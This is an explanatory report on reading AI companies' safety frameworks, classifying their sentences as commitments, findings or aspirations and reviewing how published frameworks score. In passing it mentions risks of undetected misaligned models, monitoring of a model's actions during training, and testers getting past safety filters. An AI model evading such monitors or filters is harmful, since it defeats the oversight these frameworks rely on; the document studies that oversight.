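# Grading the evidence behind claims in AI companies' safety frameworks

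## What are AI safety frameworks, and why are their claims hard to read?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which severe dangers it watches for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

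Frameworks began as voluntary documents, though some laws now refer to them. A company will promise something, report a test result and describe a hope within one paragraph, all in much the same tone. A reader who wants to know what the company has committed to do has to separate the promises from the results and hopes.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's framework shows the parts most clearly. It starts with three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but decided in 2025 that it didn't meet these criteria. Google DeepMind does track harmful manipulation, so the two companies' lists differ.

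For each area, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model should get stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice real help in making a known threat, beyond what the novice could have got from the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

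OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and chooses in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can use slower methods, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Its final decision rests on "holistic judgment" as well as the score. Anthropic also relies on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like.

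Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filtering the model's answers or protecting its files from theft. OpenAI requires them before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. By 2025 it had not worked out which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, so its rule is to halt further development until it has.

Finally, someone decides whether to go ahead with the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, only when their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies'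 models pose anyway. At both companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business, which has an interest in selling the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security, set up monitoring of Astra's actions during training and testing, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, but it did not halt all further development. Whether OpenAI followed its framework's rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on whether the new controls meet the standard the rule requires.

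### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic sorted dangerous abilities into levels and set required protections for each. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023.

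The idea spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The commitments aim to make companies manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. But the commitments leave most of the framework's content to the companies, which set their own thresholds, consult outside evaluators "as appropriate", and may change their approach as the science develops if they explain why.

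In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy from scratch in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to bind itself to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest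 protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

Four revisions followed within five months, and the current text is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework is Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that a new one was coming. Google DeepMind's framework was at Version 3.0 in December 2025. Because the texts change this often, a quotation from a framework is hard to interpret without its version number.

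### The documents around the framework

A framework seldom stands alone. Anthropic has the largest family of documents, and other companies have some of the same members.

| Document | What it is | What it mostly carries |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The standing policy on severe risks | Promises, with plans and hopes among them |
| System card | A report that comes out with a model | Test results and descriptions of safeguards |
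| Risk Report | Anthropic's assessment, every three to six months, of the overall risk from its models | Results, and judgements that rest on them |
| Roadmap | Anthropic's list of safety goals, most with target dates | Aspirations, and later a record of how they turned out |
| Legal compliance document | An account of how the company meets particular laws | Promises in terms that match the law |

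The right-hand column is only a guide to where to look first, because every one of these documents also contains sentences of the other sorts. Risk Reports, for example, are mostly results, but Anthropic promises in its framework either to maintain the safeguards that a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes. A description of a safeguard in a Risk Report therefore carries a promise that appears only in the framework. Anthropic is more direct about the roadmap, saying that the goals there are "not hard commitments" and that it will publicly grade its own progress against them.

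The frameworks also mix results with promises. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote in a single sentence that it had no model at the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before it had one. That sentence combines a finding, true as of the day it was written, with a forecast of the company's own conduct. OpenAI was still updating the framework sixteen months later, when the announcement about Astra came.

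On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked area in the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other OpenAI policies, such as the ban on using the company's products to manipulate political views, so a reader who wants to know how OpenAI assesses and reduces the risk of manipulation should read both frameworks.

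### Three sentences that look alike

Suppose a company publishes these three sentences:

> We will test every new model for biological-weapons risks before we release it.
>
> We tested every new model for biological-weapons risks before we released it.
>
> We aim to test every new model for biological-weapons risks before we release it.

"We will test" is a commitment, which binds the company to an act. Releasing one untested model would break it. "We tested" is a finding, which reports what somebody observed or measured. It is either true or false, but the evidence for it may be good or poor, since both a week of expert work and a short quiz count as tests. "We aim to test" is an aspiration, which states what the company hopes to achieve and allows for failure, so the company could release an untested model without contradicting it.

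Real documents are harder to read than this, partly because companies often write in the present tense. OpenAI writes in its introduction, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. Taken alone, that could be a description of current practice or a promise. OpenAI also writes "We won't deploy" on the framework's opening page, which suggests a promise, but a reader who sees only the extract cannot tell. Anthropic's entry on weapons that a novice could make mixes different kinds of claim even more closely. Anthropic writes that it will maintain or improve its present protections, that the specifics may change, that it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry, and that it cannot make guarantees. Each statement is reasonable, but a reader has to look carefully to see that only the first binds the company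 to anything.

Several groups have practical reasons to read frameworks carefully. A regulator whose law refers to frameworks has to know which sentences a company can violate. Otherwise, the regulator could bring a case that fails because the company had only stated a hope, or bring no case when the company has breached a duty.

Journalists have to summarize, and their summaries tend to make commitments sound stricter than they are. When Anthropic released version 3.0, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a promise to stop training past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a much weaker standard than certainty. Semafor was right that the general pledge to pause was gone, but version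 3.4 still contains promises to delay development under stated conditions, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

Investors are more at risk of mistaking a forecast for a measurement. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to announce that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true because the card concerns a single model, while the company based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. An investor who skipped the phrase about expectations would believe that Anthropic had already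 observed the doubling.

Staff may have the most at stake. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, but they can use that channel well only if they know which sentences can be breached. People also base decisions on these policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the change to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document that it would revise, so its own words could support reading the promise to pause as either permanent or open to revision.

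### Likelihood and confidence

Findings and forecasts are also hard to read because they can be uncertain in two separate ways. Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event or state of affairs to be, and confidence is how well the evidence supports that judgement.

If you ask a friend how likely a coin from her pocket is to land heads, she will say one half. If you ask her how likely the home side is to win a football match between two teams she has never heard of, she may also say one half. She gives the same likelihood both times, but her confidence is high for the coin and low for the match. Someone who watched both teams last week could move her estimate for the match to 80 per cent, while hardly anything she might hear would change her estimate for the coin.

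Companies do not always separate how likely an outcome is from how far that estimate can be trusted. In the archive of past goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of building an in-house method for finding ways around its filters that would match the outside participants in its reward scheme. It seems to have meant the chance of success. But the reasons it gave were that it had a promising technical path and that research progress is hard to predict, and the second reason affects how far the estimate can be trusted. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic put the odds at 60 per cent on strong evidence or at 85 per cent on weak evidence.

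The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tend to give only a likelihood. According to one heading, "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a model with seriously harmful aims that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". The evidence for this takes up the next twelve pages, and the heading doesn't indicate how strong it is. OpenAI's "cannot rule out", by contrast, means that the evidence was too weak to exclude Critical abilities in Astra, but it doesn't give their probability, which could be 5 per cent or 70 per cent.

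## How can a reader tell a commitment, a finding and an aspiration apart?

A reader needs to know whether a sentence is a commitment, a finding or an aspiration before judging the evidence for it. A theory from the philosophy of language separates reports from promises, and a simple convention used in internet standards marks how binding a requirement is.

### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man bought margarine. The detective can correct his record by changing "butter" to "margarine". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because nothing is wrong with it, so he has to go back to the shop.

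John Searle, an American philosopher, built on this example in "A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts" (1975). The detective's words have to fit the world, while the shopper has to make the world fit the words. Searle called this difference the "direction of fit", and it helped him sort the things people do with language into five classes:

- Assertives, such as reports and conclusions, have to fit the world.
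- Directives, such as orders and requests, call on the hearer to make the world fit the words.
- Commissives, such as promises, bind the speaker to make the world fit the words.
- Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, have no direction of fit.
- Declarations, such as "You're fired", make themselves true when someone with the right authority utters them.

A finding is a claim that something is true, so evidence can directly support or undermine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data, so METR could compare what Anthropic had written with the facts. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it doubted another part of the report and thought it plausible that those models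 had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Commitments are commissives, statements that bind the speaker to do something. A promise to test the next model isn't true or false yet, so nobody can check it as they would a finding. Evidence can only help a reader judge whether the company is likely to keep it, such as whether it has hired the testers or kept similar promises before. Mowshowitz mentions a prediction market that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. After version 3.0 of the policy came out, traders put the chance at about zero. They may have thought that the conditions for a pause would never arise, or that Anthropic would rewrite them first. Either way, their estimate didn't change what Anthropic had promised.

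Aspirations are harder to classify. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose work Searle was revising, listed "intend" as a commissive verb, but Searle removed it. Someone who announces an intention is reporting a state of mind, and breaks no promise by changing their mind later. "We aim to test every model" is similar. But Searle also accepted that people commit themselves to varying degrees, and a company that sets a public goal and promises to grade itself has made a weak commitment. In practice, a reader can check whether the wording lets the company miss the goal without breaking its word.

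### Must, should and may

RFC 2119, a 1997 memo by Scott Bradner, defines a few words used in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be good reasons to do something else in a particular case, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks a free choice. A program may still meet the standard if it skips a SHOULD, but not if it skips a MUST. In 2017, RFC 8174 added that the words have these meanings only in capitals, because writers had also been using "should" in the ordinary way and readers could not tell which sense they meant.

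Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doesn't define these words, though they often work as Bradner's do. If an employee's report of a breach proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the policy requires Anthropic to tell its board ("will promptly notify the Board") and allows it to tell the public ("may provide public notice"). But "will" also appears before "strive" and "work toward", which soften it, and in "This will likely require", which is a forecast. Counting every "will" in the policy as a promise would therefore give far too many.

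### Three questions to ask in order

A reader can sort most sentences with three questions:

1. Could the sentence be false today?
2. If not, could a named party break it, by a date or when some event occurs?
3. If so, does the wording allow for failure?

A sentence is usually a finding if an investigator with full access to the company could show today that it is wrong. She should test what the sentence describes, not the writer's state of mind, because otherwise "we hope to build better filters" would count as a finding about somebody's hopes. Descriptions of current practice, such as "we review every release", could also be shown to be false today. But they are often not based on any observation or measurement, and a company can change its practice tomorrow without breaking its word.

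The second question is whether somebody could breach the statement. It helps to describe what a breach would look like, including who would have done what and when. Some duties, such as Anthropic's promise to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, have no date or trigger because they apply all the time. These also pass, because the company could break them on any day.

A sentence that somebody could breach is a commitment unless the company has excused failure in advance, which makes it an aspiration. The excuse may appear far from the sentence, even in another document. For example, in the archive of its roadmap, Anthropic wrote "We will establish" an in-house method for finding ways around its filters, and gave a target date. This is an aspiration because Anthropic explains in its framework that roadmap goals are not hard commitments.

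Some sentences are not commitments, findings or aspirations. A definition can't be false in the ordinary sense, because the company decides what its own term means. A recommendation to others is a directive that the company itself cannot break. A forecast will turn out right or wrong, but nobody is obliged to make it come true.

### Eight sentences from version 3.4

Here are the questions applied to eight quotations from Anthropic's policy.

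| Anthropic's words | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Commitment | Anthropic breaks it if six months pass without a report |
| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" | Commitment | It applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model |
| "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | Aspiration | Anthropic could work toward this for years without getting there |
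| "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice" | Finding | One well-established reviewer would make it false |
| "We use these recommendations as the north star for our risk mitigations planning" | Description of current practice | It could be false today, but Anthropic doesn't promise to go on doing it |
| "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Recommendation to others | It addresses every developer and binds none of them |
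| "We expect that the recommendations for industry-wide safety will evolve significantly" | Forecast | If they stay the same, Anthropic was wrong but broke no promise |
| "A model is 'highly capable' if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | Definition | Anthropic is fixing the meaning of its own term |

Several of Anthropic's duties begin only when a model is "highly capable", and under the definition that depends on what Anthropic concludes. Searle compared this kind of statement to an umpire calling a player out. The umpire is making a factual claim and can be wrong, but the player is out because the umpire said so. METR could argue from its evidence that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, but it could not trigger those duties.

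Small changes to a definition can therefore matter a lot. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 required only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it was relying on what it expected. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying that it had not relied on "what we have observed from current models".

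The new wording doesn't make clear which models, if any, now count as "highly capable". That term describes a single model, while a doubling in pace describes the whole company's progress. After the announcement, Anthropic had met the threshold but still judged that its newest released model had not. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the rule that can force an external review of a Risk Report does not extend to them.

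### Sentences that are hard to sort

Anthropic writes that it "will strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. This commits Anthropic to making an effort, while keeping the goals ambitious is an aspiration. French law makes a similar distinction between a haulage company, which must deliver the goods, and a doctor, who owes only careful treatment and doesn't breach her duty if the patient fails to recover. Outsiders can see whether the goals became easier, but they would need internal records to know how hard Anthropic tried to avoid that.

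"We expect to" is harder to classify, because the speaker partly controls the outcome. A friend who expects rain is only forecasting, but if she says she expects to be at your party, you would be annoyed if she simply stayed at home, even though she never promised to come. Anthropic's expectation that it will keep meeting the industry standard on weapons that a novice could make is best read as a forecast, because Anthropic separately promises to maintain its defences. Dropping them would break that promise, while missing the standard despite good defences would only mean the forecast was wrong.

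Readers can also learn from where Anthropic leaves out "we expect to". The policy's central table lists, for each threshold, "our plan as a company" in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in the next. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on novice weapons and on misaligned AI systems. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet the industry standard where it doesn't mention doing so. The omissions are weak evidence for this, but they are consistent with Anthropic's argument that one company can't meet some of these standards alone.

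Anthropic calls the contents of the company column a plan in the column's heading. In the introduction it calls them things "we expect to achieve" whatever competitors do, and in a footnote it calls them "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". One of those artifacts is the roadmap, whose goals aren't hard commitments. GovAI reads the column as a set of unilateral commitments, while Mowshowitz reads the entire policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

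A reader can classify each entry in the column by checking the passage it summarizes. Anthropic says in the footnote that the column is only an overview and contains no separate or additional plans, so an entry can't be more binding than that passage. Publishing Risk Reports is a commitment because the section on Risk Reports commits Anthropic to it. Building the in-house method for getting around filters also appears in the column after "We will", but it is an aspiration because it comes from the roadmap.

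A clause in section 3.2 is the hardest to classify. It commits Anthropic either to keep up the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a Risk Report describes a filter that runs on every product, and Anthropic removes it from one of them a month later, it breaks the commitment only if it fails to report the removal. Because Anthropic generally reports such changes in the next Risk Report, outsiders might wait up to six months to find out. Anthropic also decides which changes are noteworthy.

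The clause gives a sentence in a Risk Report both directions of fit. The sentence "our filter runs on every product" has to be true on the day it describes, and after that Anthropic has to keep it true or publish the difference. The clause doesn't clearly stop Anthropic from weakening a safeguard. Anthropic adds only that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. That is a SHOULD in Bradner's terms, and it covers only the attempt, not the result.

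### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

The biggest argument over Anthropic's wording concerns a commitment that is no longer in its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic could not put these protections in place at once, it would monitor any new model during training. If the new model proved at least as capable as the one that needed the protections, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the security measures were ready. This wording specifies who will act, what they will do and when, and it makes no allowance for failure.

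Anthropic said in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. GovAI points out that Anthropic had broadened this exception over time, since the first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its commitments were therefore always conditional, at least in principle.

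Under its old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Since version 3.0, it has started from more modest safeguards and promised stronger ones only if its competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz points out that this omits the situation he thinks is most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case. In version 3.1, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which commits it only to considering a pause.

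Anthropic's main reason was that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

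Anthropic also complained that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could build some safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest of its own security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intention.

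Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could do Anthropic great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but any company has a motive not to make a finding that would trigger a commitment damaging to its business.

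This seems to be the strongest argument for the change, but it counts equally against the promises to delay that remain in version 3.4, because Anthropic also decides when those apply. It also supports letting somebody else decide when a model has crossed a threshold, which would remove the company's temptation while keeping the pause.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. He cited the policy's first version, which committed Anthropic to stop scaling further or hold back new models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the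 policy made clear where the lines were, and that he hadn't claimed they would never move. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons has still broken it and should answer for that. GovAI's Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive, because they think it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment on paper that nobody will follow. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that a policy like this would cause any leading AI company to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. If he is right, the old promise was a real commitment that Anthropic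 was unlikely to keep.

Others doubt that Anthropic's pledge to pause was ever a commitment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. If you promise a friend something, only that friend can release you, but Anthropic could release itself from its pledge with its board's approval.

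That objection is right about the decision to pause but too strong as a general rule. Anthropic had to publish a new version before any change took effect, so ignoring the old text before then would have been a breach. The promise therefore gave outsiders some protection against a secret change of course but almost none against an announced one. Mowshowitz calls the announced withdrawal a broken promise. Version 2.2 allowed the withdrawal, although another commenter on LessWrong argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards over time, not to remove the promise to pause.

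By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely. It is clear who would act, what they would do and under what condition, but the condition is a belief held within the company, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had been met.

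In April, Mowshowitz committed to admitting publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. He didn't define "extended", so he will have to decide whether a pause in releases counts.

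## What makes a commitment strong or weak on paper?

A commitment is strong on paper if it rules out much of what the company might otherwise do, and if outsiders could tell when the company had broken it. "We will publish test results for every model within 30 days of its release" is strong. "We will take safety seriously" is weak, because it is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly break it.

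A commitment's strength on paper depends mostly on eight features: who has to act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, what standard they must meet, how much discretion the wording leaves, how easily the company can change it, and whether an outsider could detect a breach. A commitment can be strong on all eight, but the company may still not keep it, or keeping it may not make anyone safer.

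### Strengthening a vague sentence

Suppose a framework contains this sentence:

> We may consider restricting access to a model, as appropriate, if it poses an elevated risk of helping people to make biological weapons.

The company could do nothing at all without breaking this. "May consider" doesn't even oblige it to think about the matter. Removing "may consider" and "as appropriate" takes away most of the discretion:

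> We will restrict access to a model if it poses an elevated risk of helping people to make biological weapons.

But the company still decides what counts as "elevated". It needs a trigger that doesn't depend on its own opinion, and a measurable standard can supply one:

> We will restrict access to a model if testers get past its biological-weapons filters in more than 1 per cent of 1,000 attempts.

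"Restrict access" could mean anything from withdrawing the model to making users tick a box, and nobody in particular has to do it by any particular time. The next draft adds an actor, a specific act and a deadline:

> Our chief safety officer will suspend public access to a model within 24 hours of learning that testers got past its biological-weapons filters in more than 1 per cent of 1,000 attempts.

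This looks strict, but the company can escape the duty by never running the test. It could also run the test and keep quiet about the result, or delete the sentence the night before. The last draft deals with all of these:

> We will pay an outside laboratory to make 1,000 attempts every three months to get past the biological-weapons filters on each of our public models, and to publish the success rate. If the rate is above 1 per cent, our chief safety officer will suspend public access to that model within 24 hours. We will give 90 days' public notice before changing this rule.

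Anyone who can read the laboratory's report and the company's website could now detect a breach, but that doesn't make the rule a good one. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 1 per cent is strict enough depends on what the company does about people who keep trying.

Few real commitments come close to the last draft. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally leave out how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

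OpenAI is more precise in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training and testing. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The actors, trigger, action and deadline are all clear, and the teams are expected to pause if they are unsure. But outsiders would never see the alarm, and because OpenAI describes the rule in a blog post as its current practice, it can change the rule without amending its framework.

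### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed scoring of frameworks' wording comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The figures here come from the study's third version, from March 2026.

The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are divided into four equally weighted groups. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 10 per cent if the framework barely acknowledges it. It scores 25 per cent for partial treatment, 50 for moderate treatment, 75 for substantial detail, 90 for excellent and comprehensive detail, and 100 for the highest possible standard.

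Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to let people examine a company's plans before a danger arises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
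|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
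| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median overall score is 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so the scores are not comparable to school exam marks. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

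Companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. They did worse at saying what would make them stop development. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but no company scored above 50 per cent for how clear and strong its commitment was. xAI, one of the four that scored 50 per cent, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

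Measurable standards were rarer still. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, includes figures for deaths and economic damage but not the probability of such harm that the company would accept. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and the lack of that promise makes a breach harder to detect.

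Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. They put it at 51 per cent in their results and conclusion, but at 54 in their abstract and summary. The difference comes from the group of criteria on analysing risks, where they give the ceiling as 28 per cent in one place and 39 in the other. The 28 is probably a mistake, which would make 51 per cent a little low. It is the same as OpenAI's own score for the group, and the ceiling should be higher because G42 scored 90 on a criterion where OpenAI scored 10.

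The ceiling is nearly three times the median, so many companies could probably promise more. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models scored best. Naver, for instance, promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Smaller developers may have better ideas, or they may find strict promises easier to write because they are less likely to have to act on them.

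Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. It first promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but later wrote only that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, the threshold for automated AI research included an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates". It also replaced the three councils named as responsible for governance with an "appropriate governance function", and changed a promise that the company "will" update its safety arguments to say they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither company published a list of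 changes with reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

The scores measure whether and how fully a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A company could score well for setting a capability threshold so high that it would miss a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. The scores also exclude system cards and private practices, so a careless company with a well-written policy may outscore a careful one that publishes little. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which included a pause commitment that the company has since dropped.

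### Why other rankings differ

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a broader way to judge a framework. They use seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete:

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it and whether its staff have the power to do so.
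- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can understand and check it.

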